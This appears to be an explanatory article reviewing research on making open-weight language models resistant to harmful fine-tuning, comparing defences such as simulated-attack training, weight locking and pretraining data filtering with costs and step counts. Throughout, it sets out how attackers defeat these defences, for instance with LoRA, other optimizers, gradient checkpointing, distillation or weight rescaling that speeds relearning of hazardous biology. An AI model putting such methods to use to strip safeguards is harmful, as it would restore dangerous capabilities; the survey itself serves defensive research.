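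The attack would still be quick and cheap. If the enlarged model needed the same ten steps, they would take 75 seconds instead of 27. The attack that cost $1.33 in hardware rental on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $13 with ten times the parameters. Memory could be a bigger obstacle, because full fine-tuning of the resulting 80-billion-parameter model would need about 1,280 gigabytes, or at least 16 H100s. Enlarging a trillion-parameter model tenfold would raise the requirement to about 2,000 H100s, at a total of nearly $6,000 an hour. Few people can arrange that, although memory-saving methods such as LoRA would reduce the number of GPUs needed.

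The theorem gives a size that is enough for an attacker, so these figures are upper bounds on what an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could undo SpecDef as published more simply, by combining each enlarged matrix with its compensating layer. This recovers the original weights, apart from rounding, and makes the model smaller. They say a version that hides the compensation may be possible, but they did not build one because the layer attack would defeat it too. The linear overhead would apply only to that version, and only if nobody found an easier way to reverse it.

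### Preventing accidents and stopping adversaries

Rosati and colleagues recommend curvature control only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and not for security, where somebody is. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, but a model that collapses under training cannot lose its refusals without the user noticing. They also suggest that curvature control could guard against reward hacking, in which a model learns unsafe behaviour because its training happens to reward it.

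On security, they say that even requiring a substantial training budget deters only attackers with little skill or money, and would not stop a state that wants weapons. They consider hardware that verifies what it is running, and forms of encryption, more promising.

The distinction is reasonable, but SpecDef is not well suited to preventing accidents. People who might weaken a safeguard by accident want to fine-tune the model for something else, and SpecDef stops that fine-tuning too. Many would look for an unprotected copy or a script that removes the defence, and would then have no protection from accidents. SpecDef suits a developer who wants people to run a model but not to train it at all.

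A defence that made only harmful training unstable would avoid this problem. Rosati and colleagues suggest linking particular singular values to particular kinds of data, in the spirit of the linear models of Zheng and colleagues. But curvature in those models cannot distinguish harmful from harmless answers to the same questions.

Domenic Rosati, Ali Dadsetan and colleagues have since taken up the problem in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, which Rosati and colleagues cite in their paper on removing information. A finite-sample guarantee generally uses a limited set of examples to establish something about the whole distribution they came from, but an attacker can train on data from a different distribution.

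## Defenders' own experiments: simulated attacks and costlier training steps

SpecDef disrupts all fine-tuning, harmful or not. A more selective method is to simulate attacks on the model during training and adjust the weights until the attacks fail. Several groups developed this method between 2022 and 2024, but none proved a minimum attack time. The evidence comes from attacks the defenders ran themselves, which mostly failed.

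### Training against a simulated attacker

The defender needs one dataset of harmful examples and another of examples that the model should still handle well. Training then repeats four stages:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta$.
2. Fine-tune the copy on harmful data for $K$ steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure the copy's harmful loss along the way, on a separate batch of harmful examples.
4. Change the original weights so that the same attack would do worse, train them on the harmless data as well, and discard the copy.

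If $\theta_k$ is the copy after $k$ steps, the defender is minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much resistance counts relative to usefulness. The procedure comes from meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights that learn new tasks quickly. Here the defender wants weights that learn one task slowly.

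The fourth stage is the difficult one, because the harmful loss depends on the original weights only through $K$ steps of training. In the one-weight example with curvature $h$, each attack step at learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies the distance to the target by $1-\alpha h$, so

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}(\theta_K)}{d\theta} = (1-\alpha h)^K\,\mathcal{L}'(\theta_K)$$

In a large model, the factor in front becomes a product of $K$ matrices that involve the Hessian at each point of the attack. Computing this product takes too much memory, so defenders of larger models usually leave it out and apply the gradient measured at the copy's weights directly to the original. With a single weight, $\alpha h = 0.1$ and $K = 64$, the missing factor is about 0.001, and omitting it changes only the size of the update. With many weights, each direction has its own factor, so the update can also point the wrong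 way. The defender then has to test whether the attack became harder.

The objective covers only the first $K$ steps of each simulated attack. A large $K$ takes a lot of compute, because every update to the original weights requires a whole simulated attack. With 750 updates, 64-step attacks take 48,000 attack steps in total, and 5,000-step attacks would take 3.75 million. Defenders therefore simulate short attacks and hope that the resistance extends to longer ones, and to optimizers and datasets they left out of the simulation. Their tests can confirm this only for the attacks they try.

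### The first demonstration

Henderson and colleagues used this method to block BERT-tiny from guessing a person's gender from their biography while keeping its ability to name their profession. They first replaced all pronouns in the biographies with "they". With the original pronouns, even a randomly initialized model learned to guess gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave an attacker almost no advantage that a defence could remove.

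Their simulated attacker improved during training by learning its own learning rate and output layer. A model that always answers a two-way question wrongly has a very high loss, but an attacker only has to reverse its answers. To avoid counting this as a successful defence, they applied the best linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring the loss, which made the defence modestly better.

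In the test, the attacker had 50 fine-tuning runs to search over learning rate, batch size, frozen layers and number of steps, up to 1,000. The attacker could choose the best run using the evaluation data, which real attackers would not have. The researchers repeated the whole search six times. When the defender had simulated 16 fine-tuning steps, the attacker did about as well starting from the defended model as from random weights, whatever the size of the attacker's dataset. An older technique, which removes information from a model without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect.

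Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps had therefore produced resistance to attacks of up to 1,000 steps, which encouraged later work. But Henderson and colleagues left it to future research to test larger models and stronger attackers, including attackers that train small added modules.

### Worse than training from scratch

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image models and called it non-fine-tunable learning. They shared the goal of making an attack at least as demanding as training from scratch. Each round simulated three 50-step attacks using the Adam optimizer, with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and batch sizes from 50 to 250.

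They found that maximizing the usual classification loss often made training break down. The gradient of that loss grows as the model gets worse, so the updates keep getting larger. They replaced the loss with one whose gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct answer falls.

The main test used CAFormer, an image classifier pretrained on ten easy categories from ImageNet. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, which consists of small photos in ten other categories, so random guessing would be 10% accurate. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, or 5,000 steps, the SOPHON model reached 14.3% accuracy. The ordinary pretrained model reached 84.9%, and a model trained from scratch reached 62.7%. Accuracy on the original task fell from 99.6% to 96.2%. Results were similar on four other image collections.

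(Deng and colleagues say they gave half of each restricted dataset to the defender and half to the attacker. But 250 steps per epoch with 200 images each comes to 50,000 images, which is the whole CIFAR-10 training set.)

The attack behind the 14.3% figure used gradient descent with momentum. Other optimizers did much better, as a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10 showed:

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Ordinary pretrained model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 10 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
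|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.1% | 10.4% | |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning with Adam eventually defeated the defence, even though every simulated attack had used Adam. The simulation stopped at 50 steps, but the real attack needed several thousand. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for the first 2,500 steps, so a shorter experiment would have made the defence look completely resistant. After 12,500 steps, the attacker had a model 12 points better than one trained from scratch with the same optimizer for 20 epochs. Deng and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about ten times the effort of training from scratch.

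The learning rate also mattered. At a rate of 0.01, five runs all stayed at 10% until epoch 15. By epoch 20 they averaged 39.2%, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points. Unless some runs fell below chance, a spread that wide means at least one had passed 70%, and an attacker would keep the best run.

An attacker can always train from scratch, so pushing accuracy below the from-scratch level gives no extra protection. On CIFAR-10, SOPHON could at most remove the 22-point advantage of pretraining. The attacker could also train a different kind of network. In the same paper, VGG, an older design with less than a fifth as many parameters, reached 78.8% accuracy from scratch, as good as the best attack on SOPHON.

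The ceiling is much higher for a frontier language model, but it would be hard to show by experiment that a defence reaches it, because testers would have to try attacks with budgets close to the cost of pretraining.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, against simulated attacks. Their method, tampering attack resistance (TAR), starts with an unlearning step that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. It then runs 750 rounds of training against 64-step attacks. For biology, they used six simulated attackers, which combined three ways of choosing the data with learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004.

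Maximizing the harmful loss failed differently here. The model learned to make the loss jump during the first few attack steps, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximized entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. A model that gives every word the same probability produces nothing useful to an attacker. With this change, the defence held for all 64 simulated steps.

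The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in a conference version in 2025. Most test attacks in the preprint ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000.

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| WMDP-Bio, undefended model | 70.5% | 70.5% |
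| WMDP-Bio after attacks, best of four other methods | 57.2% | 61.3% |
| WMDP-Bio after attacks, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| General knowledge (67.3% undefended) | 54.9% | 54.7% |

Guessing gives 25% on WMDP-Bio, so TAR looks far better than the other methods. But the scores after attack are averages, and an attacker needs only one method that works. If two of the 28 attacks had restored the score to the full 70.5% and the rest had left it at 25%, the average would have been just 28%. The preprint reports that TAR failed against both attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that includes LoRA. So in the defenders' own tests, the claim about thousands of steps did not extend to one of the most common and least compute-intensive ways to fine-tune a model.

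Tamirisa and colleagues expected to fix this by adding such attacks to the simulation, as they had done with an earlier failure. That earlier attack trained the model on harmless text first and then on biology. Before it was added to the simulation, a 1,000-step version raised the WMDP-Bio score to 63.9%. After they added a 64-step version, the 1,000-step attack reached only 24.7%, and the average over all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%. This is good evidence that simulating an attack can protect against longer ones of the same kind. But changing the order of the data had been enough to defeat the original defence, and a developer cannot add another attack to the simulation after releasing the model.

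They also varied $K$ between 8 and 64 and then attacked each model for 1,000 steps. The harmful loss stayed high at first and dropped later, and a larger $K$ tended to delay the drop. At $K = 64$, the loss stayed above 7 for the whole attack. A loss of 7 is equivalent to guessing the next token from about 1,100 equally likely ones. An earlier unlearning method resisted the attack for fewer than 20 steps. The $K = 64$ test ended before any drop, so it doesn't show how long the resistance would have lasted.

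The protection lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The defended model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Harmless fine-tuning still worked, since training on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's economics score from 56.7% to 64.2% without restoring its biology knowledge. However, the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest used in the simulated biology attacks.

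Sakamoto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues in which simple changes to training settings broke existing defences of this general type. They see a basic difficulty in using gradient descent to find weights that resist gradient descent, because the attacker has the same gradients as the defender. Their method instead changes the network's structure.

### Raising the price of each step

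Weight locking replaces blocks of the network with the deep stacks of thin layers described earlier, which need much more memory to train than to run. Sakamoto and colleagues first train each stack separately to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces, then train all the stacks together so that the whole model predicts the same next words as the original. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, each of the 28 replacement stacks has 141 layers.

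Sakamoto and colleagues timed the forward pass and the rest of a training step on an H100 with 8,192 tokens per step:

| | Original | Locked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 60 ms | 694 ms | 11.6 |
| Rest of the training step | 161 ms | 4,636 ms | 28.8 |
| Whole step | 221 ms | 5,330 ms | 24.1 |
| Whole step, compiled | 190 ms | 998 ms | 5.3 |

The rest of a training step takes 2.7 times as long as the forward pass in the original model and 6.7 times as long in the locked model. These ratios understate the slowdown, because the locked model's forward pass is also much slower. It uses about the same number of arithmetic operations, but the chip has to carry them out as a long series of small tasks, which is inefficient.

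Better software removes much of this slowdown. Standard compilation, which combines small tasks automatically, cuts the locked model's training step from 24.1 times as long as the original model's to 5.3 times. For ordinary users, Sakamoto and colleagues wrote a program that cuts the forward pass to twice the original's time. It can't compute gradients, so an attacker would have to write a separate program for training. The researchers argue that a training program could never be as fast, because training has to save each layer's result to memory and read it back. But one person could write it and share it with everyone.

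They then fine-tuned both versions on Wikipedia articles for 5,000 steps at four learning rates. At the three lower rates, the locked model learned more slowly and reached a best loss of 2.50, compared with 2.34 for the original. At the highest rate, 0.0001, the locked model became unstable while the original trained normally.

Sakamoto and colleagues compared how much training the locked and original models needed to reach the locked model's best loss. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens. It also had to repeat some calculations to fit in memory, which added a third to the arithmetic, so it needed 6.4 times as many operations. In GPU-hours, the ratio was 109. They treat 6.4 as a lower bound that no software can reduce and 109 as an upper bound, since it includes the slow forward pass. Multiplying the token ratio by the compiled step time gives about 25, which is probably closer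 to what a competent attacker would face.

Neither 6.4 nor 109 is a proved bound on the locking factor. Both come from comparing the best of four learning rates on each model, so a better optimizer or a fifth learning rate could reduce the 4.8 they depend on. They also apply to only one target loss. The locked model never reached the original's best loss, so the ratio for that target is unknown and could be higher.

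The ratios vary widely with the model and the data. Besides Qwen3, Sakamoto and colleagues tested models that they had pretrained themselves:

| Model and training data | Ratio of tokens or steps | Ratio of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Wikipedia | 4.8 | 109 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Wikipedia | 10.0 | 189 |
| Own 8B model, Wikipedia | 2.4 | 40 |
| Own 8B model, harmful answers | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Own 8B model, film-review sentiment | 0.9 | 14.7 |

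For harmful answers, the GPU-hours are those each model needed to reach its own lowest loss. At this ratio, the attack that cost $1.33 would cost about $22, and less with compilation. For this task, Sakamoto and colleagues measured only the loss and did not check whether the models' replies became more harmful. Training the model to judge sentiment took no extra steps, probably because it already had the necessary knowledge and only had to learn how to report it. The same may be true of removing refusals.

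### How an attacker could avoid the extra cost

The memory barrier is the easiest part to avoid. An attacker can use gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that discards intermediate results and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. At this batch size, training the locked Qwen3-0.6B without checkpointing did not fit on an 80-gigabyte H100. With checkpointing, memory use peaked at 31.8 gigabytes, less than the 37.6 gigabytes the original model needed without it. Checkpointing requires extra computation, which the 6.4 figure already includes.

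LoRA was less helpful. Sakamoto and colleagues added it to the attention layers, which locking does not change, and froze everything else. This was faster than full fine-tuning of the locked model, but the backward pass still had to go through all the thin layers, and the best loss was 2.64.

The reason the locked model learns less from each token is less clear. Sakamoto and colleagues made eight versions of their own 1.7-billion-parameter model, with stacks ranging from 142 layers to a single wide layer. Depth makes each step slower, but all eight levelled off at about the same loss, so it does not explain the poorer learning. They attribute the poorer learning to the mismatch between the new layers and the original blocks. But every version also contained layers trained briefly to imitate the original ones. The imitation could be the cause, because they did not test a model whose ordinary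 blocks had been relearned in the same way.

An attacker can also undo the locking by training ordinary blocks to imitate the thin stacks. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest run that came close to the best recovery took $7.5\times10^{18}$ operations, slightly more than it took to lock the model and about 50 times as much as one fine-tuning run. That makes no sense for a single attack, but the attacker has to do this only once and can then share the unlocked model. At the speed and rental price used earlier, the run would cost about $15, not counting the forward passes of the locked model that supply the targets.

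The amount is about a fifth of what is needed to pretrain a model of this size with the standard recipe of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. If the same fraction held for a model with 8 billion parameters, unlocking it would cost about $3,100. Recovery was still improving when the runs ended, and it was less efficient with public web text than with the data the defender had used for locking. Sakamoto and colleagues didn't fine-tune the recovered model, so it might still learn more slowly than the original.

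By design, locking also makes harmless fine-tuning take more compute, so it fails the trainability condition. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 73.0% to 58.1%. Sakamoto and colleagues expect a smaller loss when a developer locks its own model using its own pretraining data and a larger budget. Their own models lost much less on most tests, but those models scored close to chance on MMLU even before locking, so they can't show whether the MMLU loss would shrink.

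## Experiments that remove the knowledge, and why removal proves no minimum cost

A developer can leave hazardous material out of pretraining instead of making the finished model hard to retrain. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover what it already learned. Several experiments suggest that this takes more data and more training steps, but Rosati and colleagues have proved that the absence of the knowledge does not by itself guarantee any minimum number of steps.

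### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several language models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed in what the training data left out. To build the filter, the researchers used another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on topics relevant to biological weapons. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. In a weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and put back those it classified as harmless.

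The blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents in one labelled test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Filtering with it still did little damage to the model's general ability. Building and running even the most elaborate version of the filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. To measure what the models had failed to learn, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options.

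| Test, before any attack | No filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, guessable questions dropped | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The unfiltered model was weak at biology too, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio and spent the rest of their compute on filtering experiments. Filtering lowered the scores by 8 to 12 points, so an attacker had little knowledge to restore. Filtering would have to keep far more knowledge out of a model that would otherwise reach expert level.

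For the attack, they fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 scientific papers from which the WMDP-Bio questions were drawn. Each run made two passes through the papers, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, with batches of 16 texts and a learning rate of 0.00002. Two runs updated all the weights and two used LoRA. For comparison, the researchers also attacked unfiltered models protected with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted subject.

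The filtered models resisted fine-tuning best, and the researchers estimate that they outperformed the post-training methods by more than a factor of ten. They also kept their low biology scores after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same kind of fine-tuning quickly wore away the effect of circuit breaking.

O'Brien and colleagues tracked accuracy during the attack but did not set a score at which it would count as successful, so their results do not give a hitting time, and 10,000 steps is only how long the test ran. They also tried only one learning rate, so a faster attack may exist.

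Filtering seems to work for some kinds of harm and not for others. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Casper and colleagues similarly report that filtering has produced durable safeguards for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies or niche topics. They add that one implementation was ineffective on gpt-oss, though it is hard to say why because developers publish so little about their filters.

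### Ten thousand steps in hours and dollars

At six operations per parameter for each token, the longest attack comes to

$$C \approx 6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. One accelerator at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in under nine hours, for about $25 in rent. By O'Brien and colleagues' own count, pretraining the model took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which would cost about $64,000 on the same terms. The most determined attacker in the study therefore spent about 1/2,500 of what it would cost to start again from random weights.

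O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost. They think good training data may be the real bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that collecting suitable data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. But the $200,000 also paid for the test questions and for other subjects such as cybersecurity, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

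One of their experiments shows that the choice of data matters. Instead of the papers, they trained the model on the 80,000 documents from the final training stage that their classifier rated most hazardous. With the same number of tokens, the papers raised WMDP-Bio scores noticeably more than these documents did. An attacker who collects web pages on the subject would probably need more training than one who has the right papers.

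O'Brien and colleagues also tested attackers who skip fine-tuning and put a paper in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions that were each hard without a particular abstract and easy with it, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this. Fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defenses they tried.

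### Resistance expressed as a ratio

Two other groups measured how much training a model needs to catch up with one that never had anything removed. Both compared their methods with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model until its internal activations on the unwanted subject resemble a random vector.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, the subject they wanted to remove. Training on a text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights, and those weights are turned off for texts labelled as something else. Unlabelled texts train the whole network. After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method is meant to cope with labelling mistakes, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, biology in unlabelled texts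 mostly changes those weights too.

The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The attack counted as successful once the loss on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU, 325 for a model trained without the biology articles, and 350 for one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. The model with reserved weights also took 350 steps.

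Shilov and colleagues' headline sevenfold increase in steps is therefore relative to an unlearning method that is easy to undo. Their method only matches strict filtering. Some of its resistance may also come from the model being slightly worse in general. When they fine-tuned a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match their own model's general ability, the two fine-tuning runs converged in their later stages.

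Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion pretraining tokens, or about 137 million. The 350-step attack used 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many. Counting the other articles in the mixture, the attack processed about 5% as many tokens as pretraining. For a model this small, the attack takes about 12 minutes on one accelerator. For the 8-billion-parameter model, whose pretraining would cost about $1.5 million, the same 5% share would cost $75,000.

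That extrapolation probably overstates the defender's advantage. Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* and found that the larger ones needed less fine-tuning data relative to their pretraining compute.

The filter works on tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier marks the medical words and phrases in each text, so an article about farming can stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning. One version of the filter lets the model read the marked tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous biology because the models were too small to show any dangerous ability.

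Rathi and Radford attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. They tried a range of learning rates on each model and kept the fastest, which is closer to what a competent attacker would do than using one rate throughout. The table shows how many tokens each attack needed, as a multiple of the number needed after RMU.

| Method | Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters |
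|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 6.5 to 7 | 1.5 |
| Reserved weights, set to zero | 7 | |
| Not learning from marked tokens | | 3 |
| Replacing marked tokens | | 13 |

Compared with unlearning, removing documents multiplied the attacker's work by about seven in one study and by only 1.5 in the other. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over their own baselines. The studies differ in subject, model size, attack data and how well the unlearning method worked. A ratio to the unprotected model would be more useful, but it is undefined here because that model already has the loss the attacker wants and needs no training steps.

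Rathi and Radford also report a much larger number, a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for their largest model. It measures how little medicine the filtered model had learned when training ended, not how much compute an attacker needs. An unfiltered model would reach the same loss on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the pretraining compute the filtered model used (about 1/30 for document filtering). Fine-tuning the same model erased that gap after 13 times as much fine-tuning as RMU withstood.

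The 7,000 figure also seems to be an extrapolation. The smallest model in the stated range has 61 million parameters. Under the usual recipe for compute-optimal training, compute grows with the square of model size, so that model would have used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. An unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters, which is below the stated range.

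The models treated with RMU had the highest loss on medical text in the experiment, far above that of the filtered models, yet they relearned the subject fastest. A model's loss at release can therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it will learn.

### What mutual information measures

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They ask whether removing every trace of the harmful information would let a developer prove that an attack needs some minimum number of steps.

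Their measure of information is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Z$ is known. If $Y$ is the result of a fair coin toss, $H(Y)$ is one bit. The mutual information is then one bit if a model's output $Z$ always matches the coin, and zero if the output is the same whichever way the coin falls. In the second case, no analysis of the output would help anyone guess the toss.

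For filtering, the mutual information is between the set of harmful documents and the trained weights. It is zero if the filter removes all of those documents and nothing else in training depends on them, because the weights would then have come out the same whatever the documents said. Even then, the model can learn much of what a removed paper contains from a general textbook, and the weights would still be independent of that paper.

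For unlearning, the quantities are the correct answers to harmful questions and the model's internal representation of those questions. Zero then means that nobody could use the representation to predict the answers better than by guessing. This is a much stricter condition than poor test performance, because a model might also do poorly on a test if it had the answers in a form that its last layer did not use.

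### Same outputs, different training speed

A reparameterization changes a model's weights without changing its outputs. The small model from the first section multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. Doubling $b$ and halving $a$ leaves the product $ab$ unchanged, so the model's outputs stay the same. Anything that depends only on those outputs also stays the same, including how much information they contain about $Y$. The mutual information between the weights and the training data does not change either, because anyone who knows the scaling factor can recover the original weights exactly.

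But training speed does change. Suppose a developer releases the model with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.01$, and the attacker wants $ab = 1$. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes 66 steps to bring the loss down to 1% of its starting value. If the attacker first multiplies $b$ by 100 and divides $a$ by 100, the model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. It still outputs zero for every input, but the same attack now takes 15 steps.

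To see why, take any weight $w$ and replace it by $w' = \alpha w$, with a matching change elsewhere that keeps the outputs the same. A given change in $w'$ now has only $1/\alpha$ of its former effect, so the gradient is $1/\alpha$ as large. Converting the resulting step back to the original scale divides by $\alpha$ again. In terms of the original weight, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{\alpha^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

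Rescaling is therefore equivalent to giving each group of weights its own learning rate. In the example, it multiplied the rate for $a$ by 10,000 and divided the rate for $b$ by the same factor. An attacker could get the same result without rescaling by setting two learning rates in the training script. The equivalence is exact for plain gradient descent. Adam already adjusts for the size of the gradient, so its factor is roughly $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha^2$.

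This limits any certificate that depends on mutual information alone. All the rescaled versions of a model have the same mutual information, so the certificate must assign them the same number. That number is only correct for all of them if it doesn't exceed the hitting time of the version that trains fastest. It could still be large if every version trained slowly.

### Zero information and recovery in one step

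To rule that out, Rosati and colleagues construct a model that contains no information about the attacker's task and recovers immediately. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the attacker wants the answer $Y = X$. The model has one weight, $a$, and outputs $aX$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and its mutual information with $Y$ is exactly zero.

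Because $X^2 = 1$ for both inputs, the attacker's squared-error loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \frac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

The loss has a gradient of $-1$ at $a = 0$. One step at a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero and the model answers every question correctly.

A developer could produce this model by filtering. Suppose the developer adds a second weight for some useful task and trains the model on harmless data only. The filter has removed all the data that would have changed $a$, so $a$ stays at its initial value of zero. The weights are then independent of the removed data and the model performs the useful task perfectly, but an attacker can still teach it the harmful task in one training step.

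Any certificate based only on mutual information has to cover this model, so at zero information it cannot guarantee that an attack needs more than one step. Every successful attack takes at least one step, so a one-step guarantee is trivial. This holds for any attack family that includes plain gradient descent at this learning rate.

The example works because the input already contains the answer and the model lacks only a connection between the two. Something similar may happen in a large model that has learned general biology, because it already has representations of proteins, cells and viruses, and a harmful task may need only a new combination of them. Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear layer on top of fixed features. Setting that layer's weights to zero removes all information about the answers, but its output still responds to weight changes exactly as it did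 before.

They tested the construction on a real network by adding a layer to Pythia-160M, a small language model, and training it to sort news articles into four topics. They released the layer in 14 versions with identical outputs and zero information, which differed only in the scale of some fixed weights. At full scale, gradient descent reached 70% accuracy after one step in the median run. At a fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at smaller scales it did not get there within the limit of 500. The resistance of all but one of the slow versions disappears if the attacker raises the learning rate to match. (The exception has a scale of zero, where this attack cannot move at all.)

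Conversely, an attack can take longer even when the model has lost no information. Suppose a model sees one harmful example during training and then many harmless ones that pull its single weight back towards zero. However small the weight becomes, its sign still reveals the content of the harmful example, so in exact arithmetic no information is lost. Yet the attack starts from a higher loss and takes longer than if the harmful example had come last. The difference in this toy case is only about one step if every learning rate is 0.1. In experiments on Pythia-160M, recovery also tended to be faster when the target material came later in training, though Rosati and colleagues did not measure the information in those models.

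A test on BERT-Tiny, a very small text classifier, shows the mismatch more clearly. The researchers scrubbed two news categories from it, which cut its accuracy on them from 92% to 53%, about the level of guessing. A simple decoder could extract 0.115 units of information about the categories from the scrubbed model's last layer, slightly less than the 0.140 from a network with random weights. But the scrubbed model relearned the categories in about 250 training steps, while the random network had not learned them after 1,000.

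One run of the scrubbed model originally took 280 steps, and rescaling some attention weights by a factor of 32 cut this to 25. The researchers tried three learning rates on each version and reported the fastest result. The highest rate was fastest for both, so the original might have trained faster at a still higher rate. Part of the elevenfold difference may therefore come from the limited range of rates tried.

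### Rescaling the *Deep Ignorance* models

Rosati and colleagues then applied the same trick to two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. In a transformer, each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the products of queries and keys determine how much one token influences another. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves every product the same. This rescaling takes one pass over those weights and no data.

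The attack trained all the model's weights on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio, in batches of four, by plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00025. It made one pass through the questions, which took 293 steps. The researchers held back another 100 questions for testing and repeated each run with three random orders of the training questions.

| Model | Scaling factor α | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
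|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

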